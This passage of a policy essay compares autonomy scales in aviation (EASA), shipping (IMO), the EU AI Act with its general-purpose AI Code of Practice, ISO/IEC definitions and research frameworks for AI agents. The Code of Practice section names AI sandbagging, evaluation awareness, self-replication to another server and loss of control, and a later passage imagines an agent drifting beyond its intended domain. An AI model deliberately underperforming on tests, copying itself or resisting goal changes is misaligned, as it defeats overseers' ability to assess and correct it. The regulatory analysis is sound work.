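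These requirements call for modest forms of awareness. The landing system should monitor itself by indicating how confident it is in its output and checking whether its inputs fall within the limits for which the company has shown that it works. If it speaks to the pilot in ordinary language, it should be able to give information about its own capabilities and limitations, a form of self-report that an examiner can check against the design file. The representation of the situation is closer to context-awareness. EASA notes that AI systems have "situation representation" and not situation awareness, and that it uses the phrase "shared situation awareness" only for ease of reading. None of this requires the company to build a model of the system itself, and it could meet the confidence requirement with a separate statistical monitor.

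### Why the level is not enough

The required evidence depends on both the AI level and the assurance level, which reflects how much harm a failure could do. EASA describes the two as largely independent. For example, a Level 1A display can be safety-critical if a wrong reading would lead the crew to fly into a hillside. The assurance level largely determines how rigorously the company must verify the neural network and whether someone independent must confirm the result.

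It can also rule a system out. Under the 2024 paper, EASA would at first refuse any application whose machine-learning parts need one of the higher assurance levels, because there was too little experience with the methods of proof. If a failure of the automatic landing version could cause a crash, the application would probably be refused, however good its override. The advisory version might pass, provided the pilot could see the runway well enough to notice bad advice. In fog, with no other information, the pilot would depend on the advice almost as much as on an autopilot, so the company could not assume that leaving the decision to the pilot makes the system safe.

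EASA's September paper ties the assurance effort to the degree of reliance on the system as well as to the risk. It applies the same reasoning to AI tools that aviation companies use on the ground. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but EASA adds that simply putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. This seems to me the best part of the scheme, because it makes qualification depend on what the human contributes.

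The draft third issue may loosen the assurance scale. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial summary of the draft's opening chapters, describes a "net safety benefit" rule. A system shown to make flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, unless its failure would be catastrophic. The rule has some appeal because refusing a useful warning system also leads to deaths, but the safety benefit would be an estimate, and the lower assurance level would mean less checking of that estimate.

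A higher level can also remove some evidence requirements. At Level 3B no end user is present, so the objectives for explaining decisions to a pilot no longer apply. Engineers and accident investigators still need explanations, and EASA expects Level 3 to bring more objectives overall. According to mefby, the draft makes up for the absence of a pilot with "delegated oversight", in which an independent system does the monitoring a person would have done, partly to satisfy the AI Act's requirement for human oversight. The applicant would then have to show that the monitoring system does not fail in the same circumstances as the system it monitors. For example, two networks trained on the same clear-weather images might both miss a snow-covered runway.

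### Ships: four degrees, then functions

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, began with a scale as well, but used it for a different job. Between 2018 and 2021 it went through its treaties to find out which rules stood in the way of autonomous ships. For that review it distinguished four degrees of autonomy:

1. The ship has automated processes and decision support. Seafarers are on board to operate it, and some operations may at times run unsupervised.
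2. People control the ship from another location, but seafarers on board can take over.
3. People control the ship from another location, and no seafarers are on board.
4. The ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

These degrees combine where the people are with who makes the decisions. A tug with no crew aboard, steered by joystick from shore, would be at degree three despite having almost no autonomy. A crewed ferry that avoids other traffic automatically has more autonomy but is at degree one. A higher degree therefore does not always mean more autonomy, and the IMO stated that its list was not a hierarchy.

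The mixture made sense for a review of treaties. Many maritime rules assume that a master and crew are on the ship, so removing them creates a legal problem however capable the computer is. For each provision and each degree, reviewers asked whether the provision applied, whether it prevented such a ship from operating, and whether it needed changing. In its 2021 report on the exercise, the IMO identified the meanings of "master", "crew" and "responsible person" as matters to settle urgently, especially for degrees three and four. Nobody had to submit evidence about a ship to obtain a degree.

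The IMO then began writing a code for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships. Under its June 2025 timetable, it would adopt a voluntary version in May 2026 and a mandatory one by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032. The drafts that member states negotiated set goals for functions such as navigation, communications and remote operation, rather than separate duties for each degree of autonomy. They also refer to a ship's "modes of operation", which depend on how people and systems control those functions at the time.

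Under this approach, the applicant describes how the ship will operate and under what conditions, and shows that each function meets its goal in each mode. A ship that navigates automatically but has a crew to fight fires needs strong evidence about its lookout and collision avoidance, but can meet the fire safety goals in a more traditional way. A single degree of autonomy for the whole ship would not show this difference. The drafts also require planning for a fallback state, a condition of acceptable risk that the ship can enter when something goes wrong. Planning for this is harder at sea than on a motorway, because a ship that stops its engines in a storm or a busy strait may be in more danger.

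### When the level changes on the way

A cargo ship's crew might take it out of port with help from a route-planning system, then rest in open water while an operator ashore takes control. If the satellite link then drops, the ship might have to avoid a fishing boat on its own for ten minutes until an officer reaches the bridge. The ship would have operated at degrees one and two, and arguably at degree four. The IMO noted during its review that a ship could operate at one or more degrees during a single voyage. Regulating by mode goes further by requiring the applicant to describe the modes and account for the handovers between them.

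In 2023 a joint working group of IMO committees agreed that a human master should be responsible for an autonomous ship regardless of its mode of operation. The master need not be on board but should have the means to intervene when necessary. The loss of the satellite link on the imagined voyage would make this principle hard to satisfy, because a master ashore would still be responsible for the ship but unable to intervene for ten minutes.

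EASA acknowledges that levels of automation can change between phases of a flight or when equipment fails, but it keeps a system's AI level fixed. If several levels apply, the applicant uses the highest, based on the system's full capability. A system that advises for nine hours and lands the aircraft in the last two minutes is therefore classified as Level 2A from the start of its development. The tasks assigned to the system at a given moment form an "allocation pattern", which can differ between climb and cruise without affecting the level.

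Because the level is static, a manufacturer knows years before certification which objectives apply and can plan for them. It cannot avoid the hardest ones by arguing that the system seldom uses the function concerned. But it must produce some excess evidence for the nine quiet hours, and it has an incentive to drop a useful automatic function that would raise the level of everything else. The static level also doesn't show who was in control at 14:32, which an accident investigator will want to know. For that, EASA relies on recorded operational data, including the system's interactions with the pilot.

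Regulating by function and mode fits the voyage better, but it leaves more to the judgement of the national authority that approves the ship. Two authorities could interpret the same goal for lookout differently and require different trials, and owners can choose where to register their ships. I think EASA's method is better for deciding what a maker must prove before a system enters service, because the most demanding thing the system can do has to be safe from the first day. It would be a poor way to assign responsibility during the voyage, when the ten minutes without a link matter more than the ship's highest level.

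## The EU AI Act: autonomy as a threshold and as a risk factor

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies to AI in almost every industry, and EASA's proposals for aircraft must fit its requirements. The phrase "level of autonomy" appears in several of its provisions, but the Act has no table of levels like EASA's. The Act defines an AI system as having some autonomy, so most of its rules apply only to systems that do. Autonomy is also one of the criteria for deciding which general-purpose models need the strictest treatment, and the code of practice for those models lists it under two different kinds of risk. The meaning of "autonomy" varies across these uses, and none of these texts provides a way to measure it.

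### A threshold that nearly everything passes

Under Article 3(1), an AI system is a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". It must also infer from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment. According to Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, operating with varying levels of autonomy means having "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some capability to operate without human intervention.

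The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain this phrase by describing a range from systems in which a person operates every function by hand to systems that need no person at all. Only fully manual systems fall outside the definition, so a crane that moves only while someone holds a lever would not qualify. A system that needs a person to type in its input still qualifies if it then generates an output that nobody controlled by hand or "explicitly and exactly specified".

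A spam filter, which the Commission uses as an example of an AI system, easily meets the autonomy threshold. The filter learns patterns from emails that people have labelled as spam or not spam, then uses them to sort new messages. Nobody decides beforehand how to sort each new message, so the filter has some independence. That is enough even if the filter only marks messages as suspicious and leaves the user to delete them.

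A coding agent passes the test for the same reason. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that takes a task description, writes code, runs tests, fixes errors, saves the result in the company's code repository and deploys it to a trial server. It may carry out hundreds of steps after a single instruction, and some of them may be hard to undo. The agent would pass even if it only wrote code, so the number of further steps and the difficulty of undoing them don't affect the result.

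The test also does little to separate AI from other software. The Commission excludes a chess program that searches through possible moves and judges positions by fixed rules, though nobody tells the program which move to make. It also excludes a forecast that uses last week's average temperature as its prediction for tomorrow. Both fall outside the definition because their methods are too simple, not because a person controls them. The Commission therefore calls the capability to infer the "key, indispensable condition" that distinguishes AI systems from other systems.

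The boundary of that condition is also uncertain, since the Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that can make something an AI system. In November 2024, Members of the European Parliament Axel Voss and Svenja Hahn had asked where the definition ends and simple statistics begins. Table.Media's *What is an AI system?* (2025) judged that the answer left many questions open.

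Duties under the Act depend mostly on what a system is for. The table applies the autonomy test to four systems.

| System | What a person does | Has "some degree of independence"? | Usual position under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast from last week's average | Asks for tomorrow's temperature | Yes | Not an AI system, because the method is too simple |
| Spam filter | Checks the spam folder now and then | Yes | AI system, normally with no duties |
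| Tool that ranks job applicants | Reads the ranking and decides whom to interview | Yes | High-risk AI system with extensive duties |
| Coding agent | Sets the task and reviews the result | Yes | AI system, with transparency duties in some uses |

The recruitment tool is subject to the heaviest duties, even though a person makes every decision, because the Act lists hiring as a high-risk use. According to Nannini and colleagues, an agent's legal position depends on the field in which it works, the kinds of outside action it takes and whose rights those actions affect. The European Commission expects the Act to impose no duties on the vast majority of AI systems.

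Autonomy matters more once a system is classed as high-risk. Article 14 requires human oversight to be proportionate to the system's level of autonomy, among other factors. The Commission tells providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market, to consider that level when they plan oversight and other safeguards. Nannini and colleagues report that a draft European standard on risk management will require the same. If the recruitment tool started sending rejection letters by itself, its provider would have to reconsider how a person could catch a mistake in time.

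The AI Act gives the provider no scale on which to record that change. The Commission comes close to offering one when it explains that a recommendation becomes a decision if the system applies it automatically. But it also says that predictions require the least human involvement, which conflicts with its description of decisions as fully automated. EASA can reject a claim that a system is at Level 1B. An authority under the AI Act can object that the oversight of a product is inadequate, but it has no defined level against which to check the provider's description.

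A company might also argue that the Act does not cover its product at all because the product's independence is too slight. Recital 12 requires only "some degree" of independence, but one paragraph of the Commission's guidelines requires "some reasonable degree" and does not explain the extra word. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle how much independence the Act requires.

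### A criterion without a scale

The Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their products. The strictest duties apply to models "with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models. Nannini and colleagues explain that a model enters this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, or if the Commission designates it.

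Annex XIII of the Act, the European Union's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024), contains seven criteria that the Commission must take into account before it designates a model:

- the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training
- the quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes
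- the amount of computation used in training, or a stand-in such as its cost, duration or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including how many tasks it can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, "its level of autonomy and scalability", and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high once 10,000 registered businesses have access
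- the number of registered end users

Unlike most of these, autonomy cannot be counted, and the Annex does not define a unit, a set of levels or a minimum for it.

The Act lists autonomy among evaluations of capability, which suggests that the legislators meant autonomous capability, or what the model can complete without help. Permitted autonomy, or what the model is allowed to do on its own, is hard to attribute to the model because the same model may answer single questions in a chat window or administer a company's servers, depending on the software around it and the permissions it has. The same criterion also covers the tools a model can use, which depend partly on how somebody has set it up.

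The ambiguity could matter a good deal, because a model's level of autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" for designation, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* Suppose a company trains a model with half the threshold amount of computation, and the model turns out to be able to run large software projects on its own. The Commission could designate it on that ground, even though the company could not have known in advance how much autonomy would lead to designation. A court reviewing the decision would have no figure to check it against.

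The Act needs a measure of autonomy, although there are some good reasons to leave the criterion open. The computation threshold is easy to apply, but it misses efficient models like this one, which designation is partly meant to catch. A fixed autonomy score might soon be out of date, and companies could train their models to stay just below it. These are reasons to revise a measure regularly, and the Act already allows the Commission to specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII without new legislation from Parliament and the member states.

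Research for the Commission has concentrated on criteria other than autonomy. In October 2025 its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, released six studies by outside experts on general-purpose models. They cover thresholds for training computation, how to categorise models as general-purpose, when a modified model counts as a new one, how to identify high-impact capabilities, the role of safety benchmarks, and reach. The studies of capabilities and benchmarks are the most likely to address autonomy, but the Centre does not present any of the six as a way to measure it.

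The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has since invited bids for technical help with AI safety. One part of the contract concerns the safety and security of AI agents, according to the European Commission. This work might eventually produce a measure of autonomy, but so far the Commission has only invited bids. Researchers outside the Commission already estimate the length of the tasks a model can complete unaided, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Such an estimate would fit the wording of Annex XIII, though the Commission has not said it will use one.

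### Two entries for autonomy and one for self-reasoning

Once a model is in the systemic-risk category, its provider must assess and reduce the risks it creates. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed guidance on how to do this. Signing the Code is voluntary. Providers who sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act, although following it is not conclusive proof.

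Appendix 1.3 of the Code lists possible sources of systemic risk in three groups. The first contains capabilities, or what a model can do. The second contains propensities, or what it tends to do, such as producing false information. The third covers the model's configuration and circumstances, including its access to tools, how the provider releases it and how many people use it.

The first group includes "capabilities to operate autonomously" among its fourteen capabilities. The third group, which covers circumstances, includes "level of human oversight" and gives the "degree of model autonomy" as an example. This split closely matches the distinction between autonomous capability and permitted autonomy, which Annex XIII leaves unclear.

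Suppose a provider sells a model inside a coding agent that asks the user to approve each command. If a customer switches the approvals off, the degree of autonomy rises sharply, but the model's capabilities do not change. If the next version can complete far longer projects but still asks before every command, its capabilities have grown while the degree of autonomy has stayed the same. The provider would need to track both capability and autonomy to notice both changes.

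The Code lists "self-reasoning" as a separate capability, giving as examples a model's ability to "reason about itself, its implementation, or environment" and its ability to know whether it is being evaluated. The Code's glossary does not define the term, and the examples cover several different abilities. Reasoning about itself would normally require a self-model. Knowledge of its implementation, such as which company trained it, is part of situational awareness. Reasoning about the environment need not involve the model itself. On a literal reading, a robot vacuum cleaner does this when it plans a route around furniture. Knowing when a test is under way is evaluation awareness.

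If a model could not distinguish test questions from ordinary requests in a controlled trial, that would be good evidence against evaluation awareness, but the model might still predict accurately which problems it will get wrong. The Code does not suggest that providers look for conscious experience.

Separate checklist entries for autonomy and self-reasoning mean that a provider cannot treat an assessment of one as an assessment of the other. A chat model with no tools might recognise a safety test from the phrasing of the questions, though it acts only when a person prompts it. A coding agent might work all night without representing anything about itself beyond the files it has changed. The separation is a drafting decision rather than an experimental result, so it leaves open whether the two abilities tend to develop together in real models.

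The Code also distinguishes recognising a test from exploiting it. Its definition of "deception" includes detecting an evaluation and deliberately performing worse, or undermining oversight in some other way. A model that recognised the test but behaved as usual would therefore show self-reasoning without deception. Evidence that a model recognised a test does not by itself establish misconduct.

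### What a provider has to do about each item

Appendix 1.3 lists things for a provider to consider when identifying the systemic risks its model poses. The duties apply to those risks, not to the entries in the appendix, so no provider has to certify whether its model is "self-reasoning".

Every signatory must assess at least these four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyber-attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists self-reasoning, deception, self-replication, power-seeking and autonomously creating or improving AI among the possible origins, but not a general capability to operate autonomously. The drafters apparently did not regard autonomous operation as enough to threaten human control, but it surely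 makes loss of control harder to notice, since nobody is watching each step.

In practice a provider has different work to do on each of the three entries:

- To assess the capability to operate autonomously, it must test the model with tools and supporting software equivalent to those it expects customers to use. A coding model might do badly in a test that gave it no means of running its own code, and that result would say little about what the model could do in an agent.
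- To assess the degree of autonomy, it must explain its assumptions about how customers will use the model and build it into their products. It must also keep gathering information after release. If the provider sells its own coding agent, it has to monitor the model as part of that agent.
- To deal with self-reasoning, it must use test methods that minimise the risk of deception, including deliberate under-performance. Its evaluators need adequate access to the model, which may include its internal activations and its written reasoning as well as its answers.

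The provider reports the results to the AI Office before putting the model on the market. The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the office can interpret the results for itself. The Code suggests giving evaluation teams at least 20 business days for most risks and methods.

The provider must also define tiers, which Annex XIII lacks, for each of the four risks. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. For loss of control, a provider might set one tier at a model's ability to repair a software fault unaided and a higher one at its ability to copy itself to another server and keep running there. The provider then applies the tiers with a safety margin and may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps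 such as withholding the model, restricting access or adding safeguards, and then assess the risks again.

So the regulated company writes the scale, much as a carmaker assigns its own SAE level. The Code's version is more demanding, because the company has to justify its tiers to the AI Office and test results can show that a model has reached one. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one the company has already shown to be safe or the company has searched properly and found nobody qualified. Two companies may still define different tiers for loss of control, so a regulator who reads that both their models are at "tier 2" will not know whether the models can do the same things.

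### ISO's stricter meaning of autonomy

Engineers who work to international standards may know a much narrower definition from *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989), by the joint committee of the two main international standards organisations (ISO/IEC, 2022). The standard defines a system as autonomous if it is "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight. A system that merely functions without human intervention under specified conditions is "automated".

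By this standard, a spam filter and a coding agent that works all night on a task someone set are both automated. ISO/IEC defines an AI agent as an "automated entity" and notes that AI systems operate with "varying levels of automation". Article 3(1) uses the same phrase with "autonomy" in place of "automation".

The standard's table of levels is also a scale of automation. Nannini and colleagues equate what they call "full autonomy" with the table's fifth level. They warn readers not to confuse full autonomy with a system that changes its own goals or domain of use, which they place in "the domain of science fiction".

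That dismissal may be too quick, because it is not obvious what counts as changing a goal. If a coding agent is asked to make a website faster and replaces the database, it has only chosen a means to the goal. But if it starts answering customers' emails because fewer complaints would reduce traffic, it has left the domain its provider intended. Engineers might disagree about whether that is a modified domain of use or a fault. The Code of Practice already asks providers to consider models that depart from human intentions or resist changes to their goals.

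ISO/IEC contrasts autonomy with "heteronomy", which means operating under the constraint of outside intervention, control or oversight. A system could have both, because autonomy here is a capability and heteronomy is an operating condition. For example, a system might be able to change its goals and still have a supervisor who can stop it. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so those that comply are heteronomous in ISO/IEC's sense, whatever their "level of autonomy" under the Act.

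In its guidelines, the European Commission cites the ISO/IEC definition of inference and maintains that the Act's meaning does not contradict it. Voss and Hahn had asked about alignment with international standards, but the guidelines do not mention the same standard's definition of autonomy, which plainly conflicts with the Act. European standards bodies have adopted the ISO/IEC text as EN ISO/IEC 22989:2023. An engineer could therefore write "autonomy: none" in a technical file and be right under a European standard, while a lawyer who read the words in the Act's sense would conclude that the product was not an AI system.

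bidt's *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from a Bavarian research institute on digital transformation, objects that the ISO/IEC definition contradicts several others in which people set the goals in advance. NIST's is one of them. It is also hard to see why a company would want to build a machine that chooses its own purposes. The narrow definition does have an advantage, because it keeps a word available for a serious and unusual property. The Act's definition applies the same word to spam filters.

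A third meaning comes from the EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which defines "autonomous mobile machinery" as having a mode in which all its essential safety functions work within its area of operation without an operator's constant involvement. As bidt points out, this definition means a driverless forklift would stop being autonomous if one safety function were no longer assured, though it would be more natural to say it had stopped being safe. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act avoids this problem by treating whether a car can travel autonomously and whether it can do so safely as separate questions.

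### Whether the Act covers agents

Coding agents and similar systems became common after the EU wrote the Act, which does not mention them. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex in September that Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green MEP, had asked the Commission how it would regulate AI agents and whether it planned a strategy for them. Lagodinsky cited the risks of autonomous operation, interactions between systems and misuse, as well as how fast OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were releasing agents.

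He also warned that the Act's definition might not capture the actions agents take on their own, according to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (2025). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital matters, said in "preliminary observations" that the Act covers agents "mainly" as having elements of general-purpose AI systems and that its transparency rules also apply, according to MLex's *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*. The Commission would watch developments and might take further action.

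The European Commission says on its question-and-answer page that agents are not a separate legal category and that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model cover them. It calls its views "only preliminary". An agent must therefore not manipulate people harmfully or exploit their vulnerabilities. Since 2 August 2026, transparency rules have applied to agents intended to interact with people or generate content. An agent with a high-risk use will have further duties from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the use.

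Lagodinsky's objection has some basis in the wording of Article 3(1), which mentions predictions, content, recommendations and decisions but not actions. But the list begins with "such as", so it is not exhaustive, and an agent that deletes a file has at least made a decision that influences a virtual environment. Nannini and colleagues conclude that an agent satisfies every element of the definition. The low threshold for autonomy supports this conclusion, since even an agent that asks permission for every step is independent enough to meet it.

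The Commission is slightly less definite. It writes that an agent will "typically" contain a general-purpose model and be an AI system, because it will usually have some form of interface. It hedges because people use the word "agent" for different kinds of things. The hedge matters because the high-risk rules apply to systems, not models. A company might argue that a program that runs in the background and is never addressed by a person is only a model. This argument seems weak for any agent that can send commands to other software, because the connection it uses to send them is an interface.

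Even if the Act covers every agent, its requirements may suit agents badly. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act faces significant obstacles because it predates the development and widespread use of agents. Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* notes one difficulty with human oversight, which is that the Act assumes people can understand an agent's behaviour and halt or reverse its actions. That assumption is reasonable for a spam filter, whose user can retrieve a misfiled message, but less so for an agent that has sent a confidential document to forty customers before anyone reads the log.

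An agent's behaviour can also change after release, for example if it stores memories of earlier tasks and alters its approach in response. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider cannot trace. If they are right, a provider could not lawfully sell a recruitment agent of this kind once the high-risk rules apply, however little autonomy the provider claimed the agent had.

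They advise providers to start with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. For a coding agent, this would mean naming each repository it can change and each server it can reach. An auditor could find omissions by comparing the inventory with the agent's logs, whereas there is no comparable way to check a "level of autonomy" that has no scale.

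## AI agents: what they may do and what they can do

The AI Act has no scale of autonomy, but researchers and companies have proposed several for AI agents since 2025. Most of these grade how much an agent is allowed to do on its own, while testers use other methods to measure how much it is able to do on its own. A company can change an agent's permissions in seconds through a settings menu, but to change its capability it has to replace the model or rebuild the software around it. How independently the agent acts in use depends on both, and on how closely its users watch it.

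### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It names each of its five levels after the role left to the user, who may be a person or another AI agent. Liu and colleagues adopted these levels for ARC, their risk framework. The examples in the table date from June 2025.

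| Level | What the user does | Control the agent must offer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for parts of it | Acts only when the user invokes it or approves | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | Handover in both directions and a shared view of progress | OpenAI's Operator |
| 3. Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent does most of the work | Ways to collect detailed feedback, not just a yes or no | Gemini Deep Research |
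| 4. Approver | Approves consequential actions and clears obstacles | Approval requests, under conditions the user can set | Devin, a coding agent |
| 5. Observer | Reads the logs | An emergency off switch | The AI Scientist, a research system |

Feng and colleagues imagine how one agent, with the same model and tools, would handle the same request at all five levels. The user asks it to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At level 1 the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms and completes lines of code. At level 2 the agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it and does the data analysis herself. At level 3 the agent does the research and asks her which areas to explore further. She can request changes but cannot take over. At level 4 it shows her the plan only for information, and interrupts her when it needs a password or confirmation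 of the report's format. At level 5 she gets a finished report with charts.

Only the user's role changes in this example, so they conclude that the level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run alone on a simple task. They also separate autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and act on it. Agency depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs in the background all day without supervision.

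An agent's level of autonomy is easier to separate from its capability at level 1 than in the middle of the scale. Ordinary software can make an agent wait for a click, but a level 3 agent has to judge when to consult its user and what the user is likely to know. A level 4 agent has to recognise a consequential action, unless the user has listed such actions beforehand. Feng and colleagues treat these as open questions for developers. If a level 4 agent mistakes deleting a database for routine tidying, it will go ahead without asking, and the designer's choice of level will have made no difference. The level is therefore purely a design decision only where something other than the model's judgement makes the agent pause.

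They are cautious about level 5 because small errors can compound over many steps with nobody to correct them, and they think the risks may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They see a better case for it inside a sealed simulation, or where the material is so complex that a person who intervened would make the result worse.

### Certificates for a maximum level

Feng and colleagues also propose "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its technical specifications (such as its model, prompts and tools) and the environment it runs in. An outside body would issue the certificates. Feng and colleagues suggest a company, a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, or a non-profit such as METR, which evaluates AI models.

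To get a certificate, the developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a written argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The idea comes from safety cases, which argue that a system is safe in a given setting. The issuing body would then run its own private tests. A new tool or a different environment would invalidate the certificate. The developer would then have to renew it, perhaps through a faster procedure if the change was minor.

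This would answer two of the questions that the SAE levels leave to the carmaker, since an outsider would assign the label and a test could overturn it. The certificate would also help companies that combine agents from different developers. In a system made up entirely of level 1 agents, they would all wait for instructions, while agents that were all at level 5 might communicate so little that the system would be hard to steer or audit.

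The test that Feng and colleagues sketch is less convincing than the certificate. In this "assisted evaluation", an agent attempts a set of tasks, at first with no help from the user. If it reaches the required success rate, it is at level 5. If it falls short, the user becomes more involved with each round, first approving or rejecting actions, then giving feedback as a consultant would, and so on until the agent succeeds. The amount of involvement it needed determines its level.

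That procedure measures how much help an agent needs, which depends largely on its capability. Suppose a developer builds a poor agent that never consults anyone and whose only control is an off switch. By design, it is at level 5. It fails the unaided round but succeeds once somebody gives it regular advice, so the evaluators put it at level 3. A hospital that reads the certificate would then expect the agent to ask for advice, which it never does. Conversely, an excellent agent that has to wait for approval would stall in the unaided round and appear unable to do the work.

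A certificate that sets a maximum needs a different test. The evaluators would have to give the agent opportunities to take consequential actions, such as making a payment or deleting something, and check whether it always stops first. Feng and colleagues demand evidence of how the agent interacts with its user, which is a step toward such a test, but their scoring rule is not.

Several company safety policies use an AI agent's ability to complete certain tasks alone as a warning threshold. Suppose one agent can earn money by itself and another can do so only if a user clicks "approve" once. The second agent would not meet the threshold, although the two are about equally risky.

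### A scale modelled on the driving levels

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the SAE levels instead. It defines autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, usually by a "principal", the person or people for whom the agent works. At A.0 the system can act only as the principal dictates. At A.1 it can do one automated task. At A.2 it can do a range of them, but the principal must be ready to take control at any time. At A.3 it does most tasks independently but relies on the principal for critical decisions. At A.4 it can do everything in certain circumstances, and at A.5 it needs no oversight.

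The wording mixes what a system can do with what its principal has to do. The SAE levels also describe how a person and a machine divide the work, but SAE first defines the work as driving, so "all tasks" has a clear meaning for a car. Nobody has listed the tasks of an agent that can book flights, write code and answer letters, so it is hard to say when the agent has moved from most tasks to all of them.

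Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not rely on autonomy alone. They also grade efficacy, which combines how much an agent can change its environment with whether that environment is simulated, physical or reached only through people. Goal complexity rises when an agent has to break a goal into parts and balance them. Generality is the range of different tasks it can handle. The four grades make up an "agentic profile":

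| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, the same autonomy grade. AlphaGo chooses every move but can affect only the game, whereas Claude can operate a browser and send commands to other software. A rule based on the autonomy grade alone would treat them alike. The two researchers assigned the grades by judgement rather than by testing, and each grade applies to a particular set-up. They note that the same model can have a very different profile once a developer gives it other tools.

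They want oversight to increase with each grade. An A.1 agent might need only a periodic review, while an A.4 agent might need continuous monitoring and a way to override it. They do not consider A.5 a desirable goal unless the system's effects are fully contained, its abilities are significantly limited and its behaviour reliably matches what people want.

### Capability as a ceiling on permission

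*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), from the oil company ExxonMobil, offers a more practical scheme that gives each system two separate levels. The capability level, C1 to C5, ranges from a model that recognises patterns to an agent that could run a whole operation for long periods. The allowed level, A1 to A5, describes what the company lets the system do. Zheng and colleagues sum up the person's part as "hands on", "instructions on", "eyes on", "mind on" and "mind off".

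Reviewers start with capability, which sets the highest level they may allow. They then ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable, considering, for example, whether people can reverse the agent's actions and who is accountable for them. If the risk is too high, they move down a level and ask again. A system that is too risky even at A1 needs a redesign.

One of the company's agents finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. A supervising agent sends each request to specialised agents that detect gaps, read logs and start repair jobs. Each of these agents is at C3 on its own, but together they can turn "find and fix data gaps" into a plan and carry it out, so Zheng and colleagues rate the combined system C4. They deploy it at A3, meaning a person watches the results and approves the most important actions, because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt data that other systems use.

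Another system helps engineers who have to review about 20,000 field reports a year. It can query databases and calculate equipment sizes, which puts it at C3, but the company allows it only to advise, which is A2. A wrong choice of equipment is hard to undo once the equipment is down a well.

Zheng and colleagues say these two cases demonstrate that the framework manages risk effectively. The cases show that the company used the framework, but the paper gives no error rates or comparison with systems approved in another way. It also leaves to later work the question of how closely different reviewers would agree on a level, which matters a good deal because the scale is supposed to make reviews consistent. The order of the levels is slightly odd, because an agent can do less at a higher level. An A1 agent carries out small tasks on request, while an A2 agent only gives advice.

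Feng and colleagues disagree, because they think a weak agent may run alone if its task is simple enough. Zheng and colleagues also allow this in their text, but their table caps a C1 system at A1. Under a strict reading of the table, the fenced airport shuttle could not leave the platform until someone told it to. The shuttle is safe without supervision because its track is simple, not because it reasons well. A limit on what an agent may do makes more sense if reviewers compare the agent's capability with the particular job, as NIST did when it linked risk to the gap between what a mission requires and what the system can do.

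### Singapore's guidance for organisations

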